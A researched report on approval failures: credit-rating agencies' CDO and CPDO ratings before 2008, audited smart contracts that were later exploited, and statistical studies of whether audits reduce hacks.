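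The mortgage group did use information about the loans, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. But its framework for rating subprime pools changed little from about 1996 to the end of 2006, while lenders introduced riskier kinds of mortgage. In 2003, Moody's began using a newer model for other types of mortgage, which ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, but it began phasing in a subprime version only in late 2006. In the 2003 model's scenarios, house prices rose by about 4% a year on average.

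An analyst rating a CDO-squared was one step further from the loans than one rating an ordinary CDO. The analyst started from ratings that other people had given to CDOs. Each of those was based on the ratings of about a hundred mortgage-backed securities, and each security's rating summarized thousands of mortgages.

The model also needed a default correlation, but Moody's had very little data to estimate one because few securities of this kind had ever defaulted. The firm instead asked its analysts in each area how closely related they thought the assets were. Witt told the Commission that they "made them up", though in his written statement he preferred to call the numbers educated guesses.

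Until mid-2005, Moody's put these guesses into its model through a "diversity score". It replaced the real pool of correlated bonds with a smaller imaginary pool of independent ones, and the score was the number of bonds in that smaller pool. For a large pool of similar bonds with default correlation ρ, the score could not exceed 1/ρ. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between two subprime securities, so a pool of a hundred of them would count as at most seven independent bonds.

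Witt's example shows how much the rating depended on the score. A pool holds $100 million of bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and a senior tranche has first claim on $70 million. With a score of ten, the pool is treated as ten independent bonds, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than three default. The probability of that is about one in 1,000, which earns a rating slightly below AAA. With a score of twenty, the probability drops to one in 30,000, which is clearly AAA. The same calculation with a score of seven gives about one in 270.

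The score in turn depended on how Moody's sorted the assets. Witt's table, which he offered as the best information he had, gives a correlation of only 3% between a prime mortgage security and a subprime one, even though both were backed by American home loans. A large pool split evenly between the two would have an average correlation of 8.5% and a maximum score of about 12, compared with 7 for a purely subprime pool. The table has no category for tranches of other CDOs, so it doesn't show what correlation an analyst would have used for a CDO-squared.

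In June 2005 Moody's moved to a standard statistical model called the normal copula, which builds correlation in directly, and estimated new correlations from data. But the data came from years of rising house prices and few missed payments, when risky mortgages were still a niche. The Commission reports that Moody's now treated two mortgage securities as less closely related than two securities backed by credit card or car loans. Witt's sample of the new correlations only partly supports this. Two prime securities from different years got 22%, below the 26% for two credit card securities, but two subprime securities got 27%. The new correlations were much too low, and after the collapse Moody's replaced them with ones two to three times higher.

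Witt proposed examining a few CDOs security by security to see whether the assumptions behind AAA ratings on CDOs were consistent with those behind AAA ratings on mortgage securities. His superiors approved the project, but a contractual disagreement prevented him from buying the software it required.

Examining the loans properly would have exposed some of the danger, since the loans were getting worse and an analyst could have seen when two securities held similar loans from the same region. But an analyst who had read every loan file and still assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide could have approved many of the same deals. Witt thought this assumption was the central mistake. House prices had not fallen nationwide since the Great Depression, and models fitted to recent decades excluded such a fall without anyone having to decide that it was impossible.

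### Too few analysts, and one who was too thorough

Witt's group was handling 50% more deals each year. Each managing director supervised 15 to 20 people and had no research staff. Eric Kolchinsky, who later took over Witt's job, told the Commission, "Each deal was a crisis." Banks often hired away experienced analysts, and Moody's replaced them with juniors, whom the banks then hired too. Witt once tried to recruit a gifted mathematician he knew, but lost him because Witt's boss would not pay another $20,000.

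The problem went beyond Moody's. The trade magazine article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that the SEC found staffing at two agencies had not kept pace with the growth in CDO deals, and that two had issued some ratings before resolving questions from the analysis. According to the SEC, as quoted in *USA credit rating agencies SEC report* (2008), none of the agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies’ disclosure to investors* (Langton, 2008) quotes Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, as saying that firms without enough staff "often cut corners".

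Without written procedures, a rating could not even certify that the agency had followed agreed steps. Moody's CDO group had a public method, and Witt said that most groups at the agencies had nothing so transparent. But publishing a formula does not establish what an analyst must check before using it.

Banks paid the agencies to rate their deals, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Moody's charged according to the size of the deal, up to half a million dollars for a standard CDO. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take the deal to another, and Witt said that issuers almost always chose the highest rating on offer. The Senate hearing exhibits include an S&P email from May 2004 about losing what its author called a huge deal to Moody's because of S&P's rating criteria. Tax Research UK's *Senate inquiry faults ratings agencies*, a blog post quoting the Financial Times, describes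 a 2007 exchange in which a Moody's analyst told a Merrill Lynch banker that a rating could not be final until they had settled the fee. The banker accepted the fee on the assumption that Moody's would work with the bank towards "some middle ground" on the ratings.

In late 2003, Michalek, the Moody's lawyer whose testimony appears earlier, worked with Witt on two Citigroup CDOs that issued short-term debt to money market funds. Citigroup had promised to buy this debt if nobody else would, and Witt feared that the documents concealed circumstances in which the bank could refuse. Witt could not understand the documents, but Michalek managed to work through them, and Witt came to regard him as an excellent resource for complex or deliberately misleading documents.

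Michalek's thoroughness also made deals more expensive, because the banks had to pay their own lawyers to answer him. About a year later, a banker at Goldman Sachs asked Witt to keep Michalek off the firm's CDOs for the next twelve months, and threatened to call Witt's superiors if he refused. The head of structured finance had already reprimanded Michalek. Witt feared losing his job, so he and Michalek agreed to the request, and Witt planned to consult him informally if a Goldman deal needed it. The agency had an analyst who understood these deals, but Goldman could have him taken off them because it was the paying client.

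### What people inside the agencies knew

In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating agency Moody's, forecast that house prices would crash in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and would probably fall nationally in 2007, for the first time since the Depression. By 27 February 2007, an index that tracked the cost of insuring recent BBB-rated mortgage securities had lost about a third of its starting value. In March the rating agency published a test of the CDOs it had rated. It assumed that a tenth of the subprime securities in a CDO's pool defaulted at once and that the rest were downgraded by four steps. If the pool was entirely subprime, every bond the CDO had issued would need a downgrade.

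By early 2007 Moody's had calculated how fragile these products were and published the result, though it described the scenario used in the calculation as hypothetical. In April it still did not expect a significant number of downgrades among mortgage bonds rated A or higher unless losses were well above its forecasts. It kept giving AAA ratings to new CDOs through the first half of the year, and to some even after the mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July.

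That September, Kolchinsky told Witt he had learned from a senior colleague that another large round of downgrades was coming. He feared his supervisor would make him rate new CDOs that Moody's would then have to downgrade immediately. Witt wrote to the head of credit policy, who changed the rules at once so that new ratings would allow for the downgrades. Kolchinsky says in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Transcript of Interview with Eric Kolchinsky* (2010) that Moody's asked him to leave the rating agency in late October and officially transferred him out in November. Witt was disturbed by the sequence of events but said he never learned the full story.

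Former S&P employees described similar frustrations. According to *Committee hears of rating agency inertia as crisis built*, staff from both agencies told senators that managers had ignored warnings about inadequate or outdated models and had refused to reassess existing deals for fear of losing market share.

### The constant proportion debt obligation

The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a related security, is a clearer test of whether the agencies understood what they rated, because its assets were easy to inspect. It was a leveraged bet that large companies would stay creditworthy. Investors' money went into a cash account as collateral for the insurance the CPDO sold against defaults in two well-known indices of company debt. The CPDO could insure debt worth up to 15 times the cash it held. When investors became nervous, the price of this insurance, called the spread, rose,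 and the CPDO lost money on the contracts it had already sold.

Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, a study in the Federal Reserve Board's discussion series, give a typical rule for how much to bet:

leverage = multiplier × (value of future payments owed − current assets) ÷ (index spread × years remaining)

When a CPDO lost money, its assets fell further below what it owed, and under its rules it generally bet more, up to its limit. This worked as long as spreads returned to normal. If the assets fell to about a tenth of the original investment, the CPDO closed and the investors lost nearly everything.

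ABN Amro arranged the first constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), called Surf, in 2006. S&P rated it AAA, although it paid two percentage points more than the benchmark bank lending rate, while ordinary AAA companies paid close to that rate. Two agencies that had not taken part in the first deals objected in April 2007. They were criticizing a competitor's work, but they turned out to be right. DBRS said reasonable assumptions could justify BBB as easily as AAA, and Fitch said the notes did not deserve even AA.

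In March 2007, UBS arranged a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) that bet only on financial companies. Moody's gave the CPDO its top rating, which required the modelled chance of default within a year to be below 1 in 250,000. The CPDO defaulted after eight months.

In May 2008 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that a programming error had affected Moody's CPDO ratings. Gordy and Willemann summarize the allegations. Senior staff had learned of the error in early 2007, and correcting it would have lowered the ratings by up to four steps. Moody's corrected it but made two other changes to the model at the same time, and new CPDOs kept their AAA ratings. According to the newspaper, Moody's had considered a third change but dropped it because it "did not help the rating".

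If this account is accurate, the people involved understood their model well enough to know which adjustments would restore the answer they wanted. Once a reviewer changes a test after seeing the result, a pass is no longer much evidence about the item under review.

Gordy and Willemann then asked whether the error explained the failure. They ran millions of simulations from 20 March 2007, using the agencies' models of how spreads move. The average spread on the two indices that day was 0.316%. In ten million runs of the S&P model, it never rose above 1.02% within a year, but the actual spread reached 1.445% in February 2008. Under the same model, the chance of the spread passing 0.70% within six months was well below 1 in 100,000, yet it passed that level in July 2007.

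In the Moody's case, they ran 20 million simulations, and the spreads for three grades of company never reached their actual later levels together. The researchers did not know exactly what Moody's had changed, so they tried several possibilities: removing a cap on volatility that the newspaper had mentioned, raising the correlation between grades to 0.6, and cutting the speed at which spreads return to normal by four-fifths. None of these changes produced a simulation in which all three spreads reached those levels. The researchers concluded that the error and the later adjustments were not fundamental to the failure, because the correct program would also have been badly wrong.

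Spreads in late 2007 were comparable to those of 2002, so a model fitted in 2006 could have allowed for them without having to predict 2008. Moody's had also assumed a correlation of about 0.08 between the spreads of its two lower investment grades, when the correlation in data from 2001 to 2003 was 0.39. Someone could have found these mistakes with the data available when the ratings were issued, though not by reading the contract or listing the assets. An investor could work out what a CPDO was worth on any given day and still have very little idea of what it would do next. On 10 March 2008, S&P still rated Surf at the lowest investment grade, while a close imitation that Gordy and Willemann tracked had lost 86% of its value.

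Outsiders also couldn't repeat the agencies' calculations, because the agencies did not fully disclose their models and settings. The agencies therefore had to find any coding errors themselves.

The Federal Court of Australia examined one CPDO rating in detail. Bathurst Regional Council and other local councils in New South Wales had bought CPDO notes that ABN Amro created and S&P rated AAA, and they lost most of their money. The court held S&P liable in 2012, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. One of S&P's failings was that it took a key input to the rating, the volatility of the index spread, from ABN Amro, which wanted the rating, instead of calculating it itself.

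The S&P model that Gordy and Willemann tested used a volatility of 25% a year, but the movements they observed between 2004 and mid-2007 implied about 35%. Even at 35% the model failed their statistical tests, because it allowed for too few sudden jumps. Checking the bank's volatility figure would therefore have been the minimum, and the rating could still have been wrong. The ruling is still important for sign-off in general, because it treated an unchecked input as a failure of the reviewer's own work, even though someone else supplied it.

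### Misunderstanding or bad incentives

The strongest evidence that people misunderstood these securities is that the best-informed companies lost huge sums on them. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS built CDOs and kept many of the safest-looking tranches, and the insurer AIG guaranteed others. The Commission concluded that these companies had believed their own models. Investors seemed to believe the models too. The extra interest they demanded on AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs halved between 2003 and June 2005 and stayed low until March 2007.

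This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of these people were relying on one another. A CDO manager told the Commission that the steady ratings had made him complacent. A Deutsche Bank executive said it wasn't his job to judge whether the agencies' assumptions were right. Every sales brochure that the Commission's staff examined cited a rating agency's study of how stable such ratings were. Some companies, including AIG, did run their own models, but they had the same short history of rising house prices to work from as the agencies did.

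Incentives explain other parts of the record better than a lack of understanding does. Moody's staff did not need a deeper understanding of CDOs to see that Michalek was a careful lawyer or that new deals should reflect imminent downgrades. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also points to an incentive for buyers. The law required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, which created demand for high ratings whether or not they were sound.

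Incentives also affected how much the analysts could understand. Witt's group lacked time, data and experienced staff because its managers chose not to pay for them, even though the business had very large profit margins. In the final file, a mistake made because the budget left no time for research looks like a failure of comprehension.

The CDO episode gives some support to the idea that when something is hard to understand, an approver under pressure to say yes can do so without having to ignore anything obvious. Witt thought Moody's was getting the ratings right in 2005, and his only criticism was that it was not spending nearly enough on them. The episode is poor evidence that people approved these securities because they were too complex to understand. Some analysts saw the danger but could not stop the approvals, and others could have seen it with a little more time or money.

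### What an inquiry after a collapse can establish

Investigators are good at finding out what reviewers did. Moody's own publications and the people who did the work both confirm that its analysts used existing ratings as inputs and guessed the early correlations. Michalek and Witt separately described the Goldman Sachs request, and Witt did so even though it reflected badly on him.

The causes are harder to establish, because insiders gave different explanations and most of them had something to defend. McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, said in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that hardly anyone had fully anticipated the speed and severity of the housing collapse. Raiter, who had run mortgage ratings at S&P, began his list in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) with weak oversight by the SEC. Jerome Fons, formerly of Moody's, put much of the blame on conflicts of interest.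 Witt blamed the housing bubble more than any decline in standards, and spent several pages rebutting a news article that had made him a central figure in such a decline. The members of the Commission also disagreed, and dissenting views take up 126 of the 662 pages in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Federal Depository Library Program, 2011).

Moody's share of CDO ratings fell from over 90% to between 60% and 70% during 2003 and 2004. In June 2005 the firm changed its model, and by the third quarter its share was above 90% again. Moody's may have loosened its standards to win back business, but the timing also fits Witt's explanation, which is that S&P had been slow to update its interest rate assumptions. This made S&P's ratings on the underlying mortgage securities more generous, an advantage it lost when it updated the assumptions in mid-2005. Witt also compared the two Moody's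 models on a sample pool of medium quality with a 23% cushion against losses. The new model was stricter, putting the expected loss at 0.0067%, compared with 0.0037% under the old one. He acknowledged that the new model may have been more lenient for higher-quality pools, which were a minority of deals.

Hindsight also limits this evidence. Investigators searched millions of pages for warnings after they knew which ones had come true, and nobody had the same reason to collect the warnings that proved wrong. Gordy and Willemann partly avoided this problem by testing the models against calm years as well as the crisis, and the models failed in both. Inquiries also concentrate on deals that went wrong. An analyst who accepted a bank's number without checking it on a hundred sound deals would have caused no scandal, so we can't tell from the files how often a careless approval did no harm.

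## Incident reports: smart contracts that passed audits and were exploited

When a smart contract fails, outsiders can often explain why within days, whereas investigators had to reconstruct the rating agencies' mistakes largely from interviews and internal files. BlockSec's *DeFi Exploit Analysis* (2023) identified, on the day of the theft, the flaw that let about $200 million be stolen from the lending project Euler. (DeFi, or decentralized finance, means financial services run by smart contracts.) Anyone could read the code, the blockchain had recorded every transaction, and security firms have a commercial reason to publish quickly.

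Blockchain transactions are also hard to reverse, so a failure leaves a loss with a definite amount and date. A bank, by contrast, can often cancel a mistaken payment without disclosing it. But after someone drained the lending project Tectonic in September 2026, the Cronos blockchain rolled back 10,961 blocks of transactions. This recovered $111.2 million of the $120.4 million taken, according to Rekt, a news site that covers such thefts. A reported loss is therefore the amount taken, some of which victims may later recover.

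According to the post-mortems, some approvals did not prevent a loss because reviewers missed a flaw in the code. In other cases, developers changed the code after the review, the risk was outside the agreed scope, or the market moved in a way nobody had allowed for.

### What an audit covers

An audit covers an agreed list of files in one saved version of the code and lasts a set number of days. The smart contract auditor OpenZeppelin reviewed the trading project Balancer twice in 2021, and Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) have published the terms. The first audit, from 8 February to 15 March, covered two kinds of trading pool, the vault that handles their trades and several supporting contracts. The second, from 23 August to 10 September, covered only changes to one of those pools and its mathematics.

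Depositors can't easily tell whether auditors reviewed the version of the software that now holds their money. In Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee*, Dave Schwed of the security firm Halborn says that most audit reports include, or should include, a code that identifies the version. He suggests that projects automatically compare the audited software with the live version.

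Auditors are careful about what they certify. In the opening letter of *Code Assessment of the EulerSwap Smart Contracts* (2025), ChainSecurity tells its client that the summary is meant "to support you in forming an opinion on their security risks". A later section sets out the report's limitations. A depositor who sees the word "audited" will probably assume that the auditor has already formed a favourable opinion.

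### Flaws that auditors had in front of them

Raft issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price, backed by deposits of another cryptocurrency. In November 2023 an attacker found a flaw that made it possible to create unlimited amounts of the stablecoin. Trail of Bits and Hats Finance had both audited the contracts involved, and two other reviewers, Curious Apple and Aviggiano, had worked on Raft during the year. Raft acknowledged in its post-mortem that the audits had missed the vulnerabilities. Users got back 42% under its final recovery plan.

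Raft is an unusually clear case of auditors missing a flaw in code they had reviewed. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin told Blockworks that the live version matched the audited one. He added that Trail of Bits had recommended improvements to Raft's testing and verification, and he warned projects against treating an audit report as an all-clear while ignoring its advice.

On 23 November 2023, about two weeks after the Raft theft, attackers took around $48 million from the trading platform KyberSwap. The security firm ChainSecurity, a researcher known as 100proof, and participants in an audit competition run by the company Sherlock had all examined its code. Here too, reviewers seem to have missed a flaw, though an unusually sophisticated one.

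According to Crypto News Live's *Aftermath Finance Postmortem* (2026), developers at Aftermath Finance introduced an error in how the code handled negative numbers on 29 August 2025. The firm OtterSec audited the code that November and did not flag the error. An attacker exploited it on 29 April 2026.

None of this shows that the auditors were careless. A careful auditor with too little time can miss the same line as a careless one with plenty, and post-mortems seldom record how many hours anyone spent on it. Witt could partly attribute Moody's mistakes to its workload because investigators with a public mandate asked him about it, but nobody has questioned auditors in the same way.

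### Changes made after the review

The theft from Euler took place on 13 March 2023. CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis* puts the loss at about $197 million, roughly 70% of all crypto stolen in 2023 up to then. Euler let users borrow against deposits. An upgrade in 2022 added a little-used function that let users give away some of their deposits but did not check that they could still cover their loans, and this flaw was live for eight months.

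Six firms had audited Euler, but not all of them had reviewed this function. One of the six, Omniscia, wrote in its post-mortem that the function was outside the scope of every audit it had done and that an outside audit had been responsible for the vulnerable code, according to CryptoPotato. So developers added the flaw after some firms had finished their audits, and at least one later review failed to stop it. Hacken, a competitor of these firms, found that Euler's developers had also not tested what happened when a user who had already borrowed money gave deposits away.

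If each firm that read the function had an independent one-in-two chance of spotting the flaw, the chance of it being missed would have been one in 64 with six firms reading and one in two with only one. A depositor who knew only that six firms had audited Euler could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

Fixing one bug can introduce another. In September 2026, self-described "white hat" (well-meaning) hackers took 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from Liquid Network, a sidechain (a separate network that holds bitcoin and issues its own tokens against it). They later returned $266.5 million and kept about $47 million as a reward, according to *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026). The bug was in the network's software, not in a smart contract. The cryptocurrency researcher Narula (2026) writes that an attempted fix for a different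 bug apparently introduced it. Blockstream, the company that runs Liquid, has blamed a flawed AI-related bug fix, according to *Bitcoin Red Team Says Blockstream Was Warned Before Liquid Exploit* (Whale Alert, 2026).

A group of organisations approves what happens on Liquid, and Narula points out that expanding it to 10,000 or 100,000 members would not have made a meaningful difference. Members who run the same faulty program reach the same wrong answer. Some members were apparently still running an older version without the bug, and the network split in two when the false transaction arrived. That split did more to expose the problem than extra approvals from members running the faulty version could have.

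### Four firms and a rounding error at Balancer

Balancer runs pools of tokens that users can trade against. On 3 November 2025, attackers stole funds from some of these pools and from other projects that had copied Balancer's code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total above $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered. The code rounded certain amounts in the same direction whatever the trade. The resulting error was negligible in ordinary trades but significant when the amounts were tiny.

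Four independent firms had reviewed parts of Balancer, and two of them have explained in detail why their approval did not cover the theft.

OpenZeppelin says the vulnerable code was added after its audit in early 2021. In the version it audited, Balancer's programmers had written a comment beside the rounding calculation. They said they expected the effect to be minimal, with no error at all unless somebody replaced one particular function. From July 2021, programmers replaced that function in several new kinds of pool. They added one of these on 1 September, during OpenZeppelin's second audit, which covered other code. On 20 September, ten days after that audit ended, they added the kind that attackers mainly targeted four years later. A later version of the comment still described the effect as minimal but omitted the warning about replacing the function.

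The other firm, Trail of Bits, had come much closer to the flaw. *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes its three reviews in 2021 and another in 2022. In April 2021 the flaw did not yet exist, but the auditors found similar rounding problems and wrote an appendix on how to manage them. That October they reported a rounding issue in one of the new kinds of pool. They couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it there, so they marked its severity as "undetermined" and recommended fuzzing (running the code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs).

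In September 2022 Trail of Bits reviewed the kind of pool that attackers later drained, but the agreed scope explicitly excluded the math library these pools used. The firm now says the attackers exploited a vulnerability it had reported in October 2021.

Both firms have a reputation to protect, and both place the decisive failure outside their own work. But their accounts are more credible than most self-defences because readers can check the dates, code versions and scope limits against public records. The accounts are also compatible, since OpenZeppelin never had the dangerous combination to review and Trail of Bits saw part of it but could not say how much it mattered.

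The "undetermined" rating was honest. A loss of the smallest possible unit looks trivial, and Trail of Bits explains that attackers can profit from it only under particular conditions, such as a pool with little money in it and certain settings. The auditor therefore had to judge the economics as well as the arithmetic. Few people in the industry saw rounding as a serious threat in 2021, when the biggest thefts involved stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. By 2023 a rounding flaw had emptied Hundred Finance, and in 2024 attackers used the same kind of flaw against Sonne Finance.

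Trail of Bits rated Balancer's arithmetic "Moderate" in 2021, but it has since tightened its standards and would now rate any code without a comprehensive approach to rounding as "Weak". The change did not help contracts it had already reviewed. Balancer had more than two years after the Hundred Finance theft to re-examine the unresolved finding. A team that keeps a list of such findings can recheck them whenever a similar attack succeeds elsewhere.

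Misjudging a bug's severity has caused other losses. Rekt reports that Cosmos Labs, which maintains software shared by several blockchains, learned of a bug in April 2026 but apparently underestimated it. Around the end of August, attackers used the bug to take tokens worth about $3.6 million from MANTRA and $7.5 million from TAC. In both the Balancer and Cosmos cases, somebody had read the code closely enough to find the problem but lacked a good estimate of its consequences.

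### Correct code in an unsafe system

KelpDAO lost $292 million on 18 April 2026, which seems to be the year's largest loss by a project whose smart contracts had passed an audit. KelpDAO ran a bridge, a service that holds tokens on one blockchain and releases them when it gets evidence of a matching deposit on another. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm these deposits. Attackers fed the verifier false information, and the bridge released tokens without a matching deposit.

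According to OpenZeppelin, every contract involved worked as designed. The firm says auditors look for faults in the contract code, such as arithmetic errors and incorrect access controls. They don't typically examine how a project has set up the outside services it uses, or what happens when attackers take over the servers behind those services. The bridge's weakness was easy to understand, but looking for it wasn't part of the auditors' job. Anyone who asked what would happen if the one verifier was wrong would have seen that the bridge could lose everything.

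The damage spread to Aave, a lending project whose own contracts also worked correctly. The attackers deposited most of the stolen tokens there and borrowed $190 million against them. This left Aave facing $123 million to $230 million in bad debt, depending on how the losses were shared. An auditor could have understood every line of Aave's code and still not known that one of the tokens it accepted depended on a single verifier outside that code. Moody's CDO analysts were in a similar position when they relied on another group's ratings.

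Those involved disagree about who was responsible. LayerZero, which supplied both the bridge's messaging system and the verifier, said KelpDAO had ignored repeated recommendations to use several verifiers, according to Rekt's *Wrong Attack Surface*. OpenZeppelin says that LayerZero's best-practice guide did recommend several, but that the single-verifier setup was common and appeared in default reference materials. After the theft, LayerZero announced that it would stop signing messages for any project with only one verifier, which it could presumably have done earlier. OpenZeppelin has an interest too, since it sells the continuous reviews it recommends as a remedy.

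Two and a half weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers took about $280 million from Drift, a project on the Solana blockchain. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift as saying that the attackers had rapidly taken over its Security Council's administrative powers. The formal verification firm Runtime Verification describes a several-week campaign to deceive the people who held the signing keys. Rekt observes that two firms had found the code to be fine, but neither had checked who was allowed to sign for it.

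Widening audits to cover staff and suppliers as well as software would help in cases like these, but audits would take longer and cost more. A cheaper precaution is to limit how much money can leave in an hour. Trail of Bits recommends such limits, along with time delays and emergency stops, because they reduce the damage from attacks nobody anticipated. KelpDAO blocked further activity within the hour, but the $292 million was already gone.

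### Prices nobody had allowed for

A lending contract that relies on market prices can lend far too much if someone briefly inflates the price of the collateral. In the Tectonic theft, the attacker raised the price of the project's own token roughly 300-fold before borrowing against it. The theft illustrates an economic weakness and doesn't necessarily mean that an audit failed.

A reviewer can check for this weakness without predicting the market by comparing the cost of pushing up the token's price with the amount a borrower could then take out. If the loan is bigger than the cost, the project is unsafe however well the code is written. But a token that is expensive to manipulate when trading is busy may become cheap to manipulate when trading slows, so an audit's finding may not hold after the date of the report.

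Sometimes people see the danger beforehand. In September 2026, an attacker used a false price 8,306 times the real one to borrow $3.5 million from the lending project Nostra. According to Rekt, Pragma, a company that supplied price data, says it had warned Nostra that this price feed was high-risk. If so, Nostra chose to keep using the feed despite the warning.

Technical assumptions can also stop being true. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Ethereum Foundation researchers warned users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their money over the coming weeks because a piece of mathematics it uses is no longer secure. Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, and nobody can change its contracts. An auditor who approved that mathematics years ago may have been right to do so, but the approval would no longer show that the contracts are safe, even though the code has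 not changed.

### Bybit and the false screen

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 was a different kind of failure. Rekt's *Loopscale* lists the loss as $1.43 billion and attributes it to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. It was then the largest crypto theft on record, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* reports a larger one since, of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance.

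Several people had to approve the Bybit transaction. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Understanding everything on the screen would not have protected them, and requiring more signatures would not have helped much if every signer relied on the same display.

DefiLlama's *Crypto hacks*, a running list of incidents, includes two smaller cases from 1 December 2026. The Litecoin wallet Electrum-LTC showed some users false transactions as legitimate, and when they tried to raise the fee on a payment, they signed a payment to an attacker. At Unlock Protocol, an attacker won a vote for a proposal that looked like an AI and automation initiative but gave the attacker control of several important contracts, which led to a loss of about $19,200.

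The defence in such cases is to check the facts through a second source. A signer can read the transaction on a separate device that works out its effect directly from the data being signed, and voters can ask someone other than the proposer to explain what a proposal would do. An engineer who approves a code change after reading only an AI-written summary faces a similar but milder risk. The engineer can easily open the actual change, but the summary is useful because it saves the engineer from reading it.

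### The auditors' reply

Auditors respond that they never promised safety, and the wording of their reports supports this. They also argue that the public sees only their failures. Brener and colleagues write that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities before the code went live.

This is a reasonable defence, though the number is hard to interpret. OpenZeppelin decided what counted as high severity, and nobody knows how many of the 700 flaws attackers would have found or the developers would have caught themselves. Still, finding them probably prevented at least some thefts. The argument about scope is more awkward for the industry, because OpenZeppelin itself complains that people have often treated "audited" as meaning "secure", and projects that advertise their audits to depositors benefit from that confusion.

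Post-mortems can't show how good auditors are. Suppose 1,000 contracts are audited and each contains one serious flaw. If auditors find 95% of the flaws, 50 contracts remain open to attack, and if they find only half, 500 do. In either case, a news report about any one theft would describe the contract as audited. To learn whether audits reduce losses on average, researchers also need to count the contracts that weren't exploited.

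Post-mortems are also a poor guide to how common each cause is. Attackers target projects that hold a lot of money, and these projects can usually afford several audits. As auditors remove the simpler coding errors, a larger share of the remaining thefts will come from stolen keys, false prices and badly configured services. A run of thefts that no code audit could have stopped may therefore be partly a sign that code audits work. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* suggests that roughly this shift had happened by the spring of 2026. It reports that neither of April's two biggest losses, at Drift and KelpDAO, was a smart contract exploit, and quotes Mitchell Amador of the security company Immunefi as saying that "protocol security has improved dramatically".

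Lists of thefts omit flaws that were fixed before anyone exploited them, so records of near misses are also useful. OpenZeppelin's annual review of smart contract bugs (Vora, Lei and colleagues, 2026) now includes flaws found through audits, contests and rewards for reporting bugs, as well as those that led to thefts. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, Schneier describes a near miss in the cryptocurrency Zcash. The project had hired the researcher Taylor Hornby to look for serious flaws in a payment system introduced in 2022. On 29 May, using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, he found one that would have let an attacker create coins from nothing. The Zcash team fixed the flaw, which had been there for about as long as Balancer's.

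## Outcome statistics: how rated securities and audited contracts performed

To find out what an approval is worth, researchers have to compare artifacts that received it with ones that did not. Several teams have tried this for smart contract audits and credit ratings. The comparison is difficult because people who seek an approval, or a second one, differ from those who don't.

### Why a count of hacked projects misleads

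Even if most hacked projects had passed an audit, as skeptics sometimes claim, this would be weak evidence against audits, because audited projects may outnumber unaudited ones. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 projects buy an audit, and that an audit halves the chance of a hack from 6% to 3%. Attackers will then hack 24 audited projects and 12 unaudited ones, so two-thirds of the victims will have had an audit.

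The same mistake can also make auditors look better than the evidence warrants. In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues traced 140 of the vulnerabilities exploited between April 2018 and April 2022 to unaudited projects and 43 to audited ones. Audited projects therefore account for about 23% of the total, which reflects well on auditors only if more than 23% of all projects had an audit. If 46% did, as in a later and larger sample, audited projects were exploited about a third as often as unaudited ones. If only 10% did, audited projects were exploited nearly three times as often. Feng and colleagues collected data only on projects that had been attacked, so their counts can't show whether audited projects were exploited less often.

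### Audited and unaudited projects compared

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,108 DeFi projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had hired an auditor before launch. Attackers hacked 4% within six months of launch.

In the raw data, audited projects were more likely to be hacked than unaudited ones. Landsman and colleagues attribute this to the kind of project that buys an audit, and compare it to how high-crime neighbourhoods tend to have more police stations. Projects with larger deposits, more social media followers and more outside funding were more likely to hire an auditor. So were projects that ran on several blockchains or relied on oracles, services that feed outside data such as prices into a contract. These features also give attackers more to steal or more ways to attack.

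The researchers then matched audited projects with unaudited ones that had similar features, and the difference disappeared. The two groups did not differ significantly in their likelihood of being hacked or in the size of their losses.

Matching can't correct for things researchers don't observe, such as how worried developers were about their own code, so the team also used a natural experiment. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a project had been independently audited. The audit rate then rose by about 11 percentage points among projects governed by token-holder votes, but the extra audits had no detectable effect on hacks.

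Audits may still reduce risk modestly. Only about 160 projects in the sample suffered a hack in their first six months, so even a simple comparison would probably miss a one-fifth reduction in risk. The FBI test is even less likely to detect an effect. About 330 projects had this form of governance, and the advice can account for at most 37 or so extra audits. At a 4% hack rate, attackers would have hit only one or two of those projects without the audits. But if a typical audit halved the risk, the matched comparison would probably have shown it.

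Landsman and colleagues also report that audits by "top-tier" firms do reduce hacks, but this evidence is weaker. They define a top-tier firm as one of the three with the largest market share over the previous six months, so the label measures popularity. The paper lists six firms, including CertiK and Hacken but not OpenZeppelin or Trail of Bits. Using one statistical correction for the choice of auditor, they found no benefit from a top-tier firm. They found a benefit using two others, one based on differences between blockchains and the other on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

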